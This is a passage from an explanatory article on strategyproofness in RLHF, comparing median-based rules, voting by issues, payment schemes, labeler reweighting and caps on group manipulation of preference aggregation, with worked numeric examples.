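This reasoning works for one feature at a time, so the method needs features that can be adjusted independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume the average feature values that policies can achieve form a hyperrectangle, so any achievable value of one feature can be combined with any achievable value of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if that weight is negative. Each labeler in effect casts one vote per feature, for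 more or for less, and has no reason to vote against their own preference.

Without the box, the median can reward lying. Suppose the only responses are again a, with ½ of each feature, and b, with ¾ of humour and no detail. Three labelers have the following weights.

| Labeler | Humour | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0.4 |
| second | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| third | 2 | 0.6 |

The medians are 1 for humour and 0.6 for detail, so the reward is 0.80 for a and 0.75 for b. The first labeler prefers b, by 0.75 to 0.70. If they report a humour weight of 2, the median for humour rises to 2, and b wins by 1.5 to 1.3. The lie works because choosing more humour here means giving up detail, so the size of the median weight matters as well as its sign.

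Real responses involve many such trade-offs. For example, a reply can't be both very short and very thorough. A writer also can't adjust the coordinates of a text embedding independently. The hyperrectangle assumption is therefore the hardest to satisfy with language models, although linear rewards are a strong assumption too.

Under these assumptions, the most that a labeler can gain by lying is, with high probability, at most a constant times

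κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per labeler and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The factor κ measures how poorly the labeler's comparisons cover the feature values that any policy might produce. Most guarantees for learning from fixed data only require the comparisons to cover the best policy. This one has to cover every policy, because a lie could steer training anywhere. If the method knew each labeler's weights exactly, honesty would be exactly optimal, and the remaining incentive comes from estimation errors that can give a median the wrong sign.

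If the labelers are honest, the shortfall from the best average reward is at most

a constant × √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + a constant × k · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × C,

where C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy. The same bound holds if labelers lie in whatever way is always best for them. The first term comes from using a median instead of an average and shrinks with more labelers. The second comes from limited data and grows with k, so doubling the number of labelers requires about four times as many comparisons from each one. With 100 labelers and 15 features, k · √(d/n) doesn't fall to 1 until each labeler has judged 150,000 pairs. This is an upper bound, and the method might do much better in practice, but the paper's main text contains no experiments that would show it.

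The first term also needs a condition that the theorem leaves out. When preferences are skewed, the median does not approach the average as labelers are added, contrary to a claim in the proof about a broad class of distributions that includes skewed ones. Suppose 10% of labelers give a feature a weight of 1 and the other 90% give it a weight of −0.05. The average weight is 0.055, so the policy with the highest average reward includes as much of the feature as possible. The median is −0.05 however many labelers take part, so the method includes as little as possible. Preferences in the Pell Grant example from the first section are skewed in the same way. The median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how strongly the minority feels, even when the minority is truthful.

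### When standard RLHF is strategyproof

A more recent result seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) report in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule when labelers always choose the response they value more. Their labelers also have rewards that are linear in known features. The main difference is what the trained model does.

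In their framework, each query offers the deployed model two responses, y and c, and the model picks y with probability σ(r(y) − r(c)). They measure a person's welfare by how much better the model's choices are for that person than coin flips. They assume that training comparisons and deployment queries have the same distribution.

Under this assumption, the Bradley–Terry fit gives everyone the same welfare as drawing a random labeler for each query and following that labeler's choice. The fitted model may get individual queries wrong, but at the minimum of the loss, its errors cancel when averaged over queries, weighted by their feature differences. Welfare is an average of this form, so the errors cancel there too.

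Suppose the labelers always choose what they prefer. A labeler's welfare is then a sum over queries, and the label on one query affects only that query's term, which is highest when the label is honest. By the same argument, honesty is also best if the majority decides each query outright. Wojtowicz and colleagues call all such rules voting by issues, where each query is one issue.

An annotator who buries A below C wants the model to write A less often when the alternative is B. This fails in the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues, which assumes that the model chooses between two responses offered in a query. There, the false label only makes the model pick C more often when a query offers A and C, which hurts the annotator. In ordinary use, a language model can write anything, and training raises the probability of high-reward responses at the expense of all others. The label on A against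 C then affects how often the model writes B.

The two settings can share a reward model. Suppose that queries are pairs drawn independently from the reference pool. By the identity behind the Borda theorem, the fitted model's average win rate for y is S(y). A system that chooses between two draws using the model's win probabilities therefore outputs y with probability 2 · μ(y) · S(y), which is the Borda lottery. If the developer uses the same rewards to train a policy with a small τ, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest Borda score, and burying becomes advantageous again. The result of Wojtowicz and colleagues is therefore correct for a system that chooses between two given drafts, which a developer could build, but it doesn't show that RLHF as developers normally use it is strategyproof.

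Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that even with two-way queries, every labeler gains by exaggerating if labels are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who would choose y over c 60% of the time gets five times as much influence on that pair by always choosing y, because the label frequency is then 50 percentage points from an even split instead of 10. No single label names a response that the person likes less, so this isn't a lie in the ordinary sense, but it hides how close the choice was. The gap between the noisy and deterministic cases shrinks exponentially as labelers become more decisive.

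The welfare loss from voting by issues depends on how people disagree. Suppose one labeler in ten cares ten times as much about a query as each of the other nine, who want the opposite answer. Choosing that labeler's answer gives the higher total, by 10 to 9, but a random dictatorship sides with the nine 90% of the time and does worse overall than a coin flip. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare. This is worse than the 1/k limit of Kleine Buening and colleagues because a bad answer can have negative value in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework.

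They also measured the welfare loss on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. The last dataset covers 2,387 of the annotators recruited by Zhang and colleagues, with responses reduced to 15 features. The random dictatorship lost a limited fraction of the best possible welfare on all four datasets, and it lost less where majorities were larger. Some people were still worse off than under coin flips. These results are evidence that the worst case is not typical. But the researchers calculated the losses from fitted preferences, so the results depend on how well 15 features describe what people want. The annotators also had no reason to lie.

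### Charging for influence

Another approach keeps a rule that responds strongly to preferences but charges participants for the effect of their reports. In the best-known scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes everyone else.

In the example of humour and detail, the first labeler's lie changes the choice from a to b and leaves the second labeler ½ worse off. The first labeler would therefore pay ½ for a response worth ¾ to them, leaving them with ¼. If they report honestly, they get a, which is worth ½ to them, and pay nothing, because the second labeler would have chosen a anyway.

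*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a payment rule under which honest reporting is always best. The rule was tested by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with pairs of reward models, which measured harmlessness and humour for a helpful assistant, and quality and faithfulness for summaries of Reddit posts. In the tests, participants could benefit by distorting their reports when there were no payments, but honesty gave the highest return when payments were included.

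The participants in this setting supply whole reward models, which is practical for a few organisations that want to influence a shared model and can pay to do so, but not for annotators. A developer pays its annotators and would have to explain why their pay fell when their opinions changed the result. Calculating the charges also requires knowing how much money each outcome is worth to everyone else, which a choice between two responses doesn't reveal. Kleine Buening and colleagues add that payments are often impractical in real applications. Even where payments work, people with more money can afford more influence, so a well-funded campaign could still get its way.

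### Changing how much each labeler counts

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use weights instead of payments. Labelers give feedback over T rounds, and the mechanism adjusts each labeler's weight so that honest feedback is in their interest. They measure performance by regret, the total shortfall from the best available choice. If the labelers' feedback is simply averaged, regret grows in proportion to T, so the error per round never disappears. With the adjusted weights, regret grows roughly as √T. Ignoring constants, the average error per round after 10,000 rounds is about 1% of its initial size. Hao and Duan tested the mechanism only in simulation.

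Hao and Duan aim to identify the most accurate labeler, which makes sense when the question has a right answer, such as whether a summary is faithful. When labelers disagree about values, none of them is the most accurate, and giving one person more weight moves the rule toward a dictatorship. Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that Hao and Duan assume labelers want to influence the estimated reward, whereas someone with a stake in a language model cares about what it writes and can exploit that difference by burying a response.

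### Capping what a group can gain

Instead of removing the incentive to lie, a rule can limit how much a group gains from it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a condition called population-bounded manipulability. Suppose a share w of annotators all rank the same response first. However they change their other rankings, the probability of that response must not exceed

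γ₁ · w + γ₂, with γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1.

With γ₁ = 1, a group that makes up 10% of annotators can secure at most 10% probability for its favourite. A smaller γ₁ gives a weaker limit, but no group can make its favourite certain unless the group includes every annotator. The condition allows individuals to gain by lying, so it is not a form of strategyproofness.

Kim and colleagues prove that choosing the Borda winner violates this condition for every γ, and so does a maximal lottery. A random dictatorship satisfies it with γ₁ = 1, but a developer can't run one from pairwise data, because populations with different favourites can produce the same pairwise percentages. For example, if half of the annotators rank A, B, C and half rank C, B, A, every pair is split evenly. The same is true if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. But the favourites are A and C in the first population and B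 and C in the second.

The data do limit each response's possible share of first places. Everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to each rival, so its share can't exceed its worst head-to-head result. In the three-response example, these ceilings are 55% for A, 30% for B and 25% for C, and the true shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. Kim and colleagues similarly use pairwise data to work out which first-place shares are possible, and build a policy close to them.

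A simplified version sets each response's probability in proportion to its ceiling, giving 50% for A, 27% for B and 23% for C. If the 10% of annotators whose true ranking is B, A, C report B, C, A instead, the split becomes 45%, 30% and 25%. The lie benefits those who value A at less than about 0.55, on a scale where B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, but it raises B's probability by less than three percentage points.

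This version also has a general limit on the favourite's probability. The ceilings of the other responses add up to at least 1 − w, because the people who rank those responses first are not lying. The favourite's ceiling is at most 1, so its probability is at most 1/(2 − w). This bound never exceeds ½ + w/2, so the condition holds with γ₁ = γ₂ = ½. A group of 10% can therefore get at most 53% for its favourite. By contrast, with eight copies of a weak answer in the pool, a group slightly larger than 10% could make its favourite the Borda winner and, with strong training, get nearly 100%.

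Proportional rules have their own drawback, because a model trained with one keeps writing a response that most people reject if enough annotators rank it first. Kim and colleagues offer an adjustable version that gives up proportionality as it moves toward the Condorcet winner. The simplified version is also sensitive to clones. If someone adds an exact copy of A and annotators split evenly between the two, each copy has a ceiling of 50%. Together they get 65% of the probability, up from 50% for A alone, so a group that can't gain much by lying could gain more by adding paraphrases of its favourite answer.
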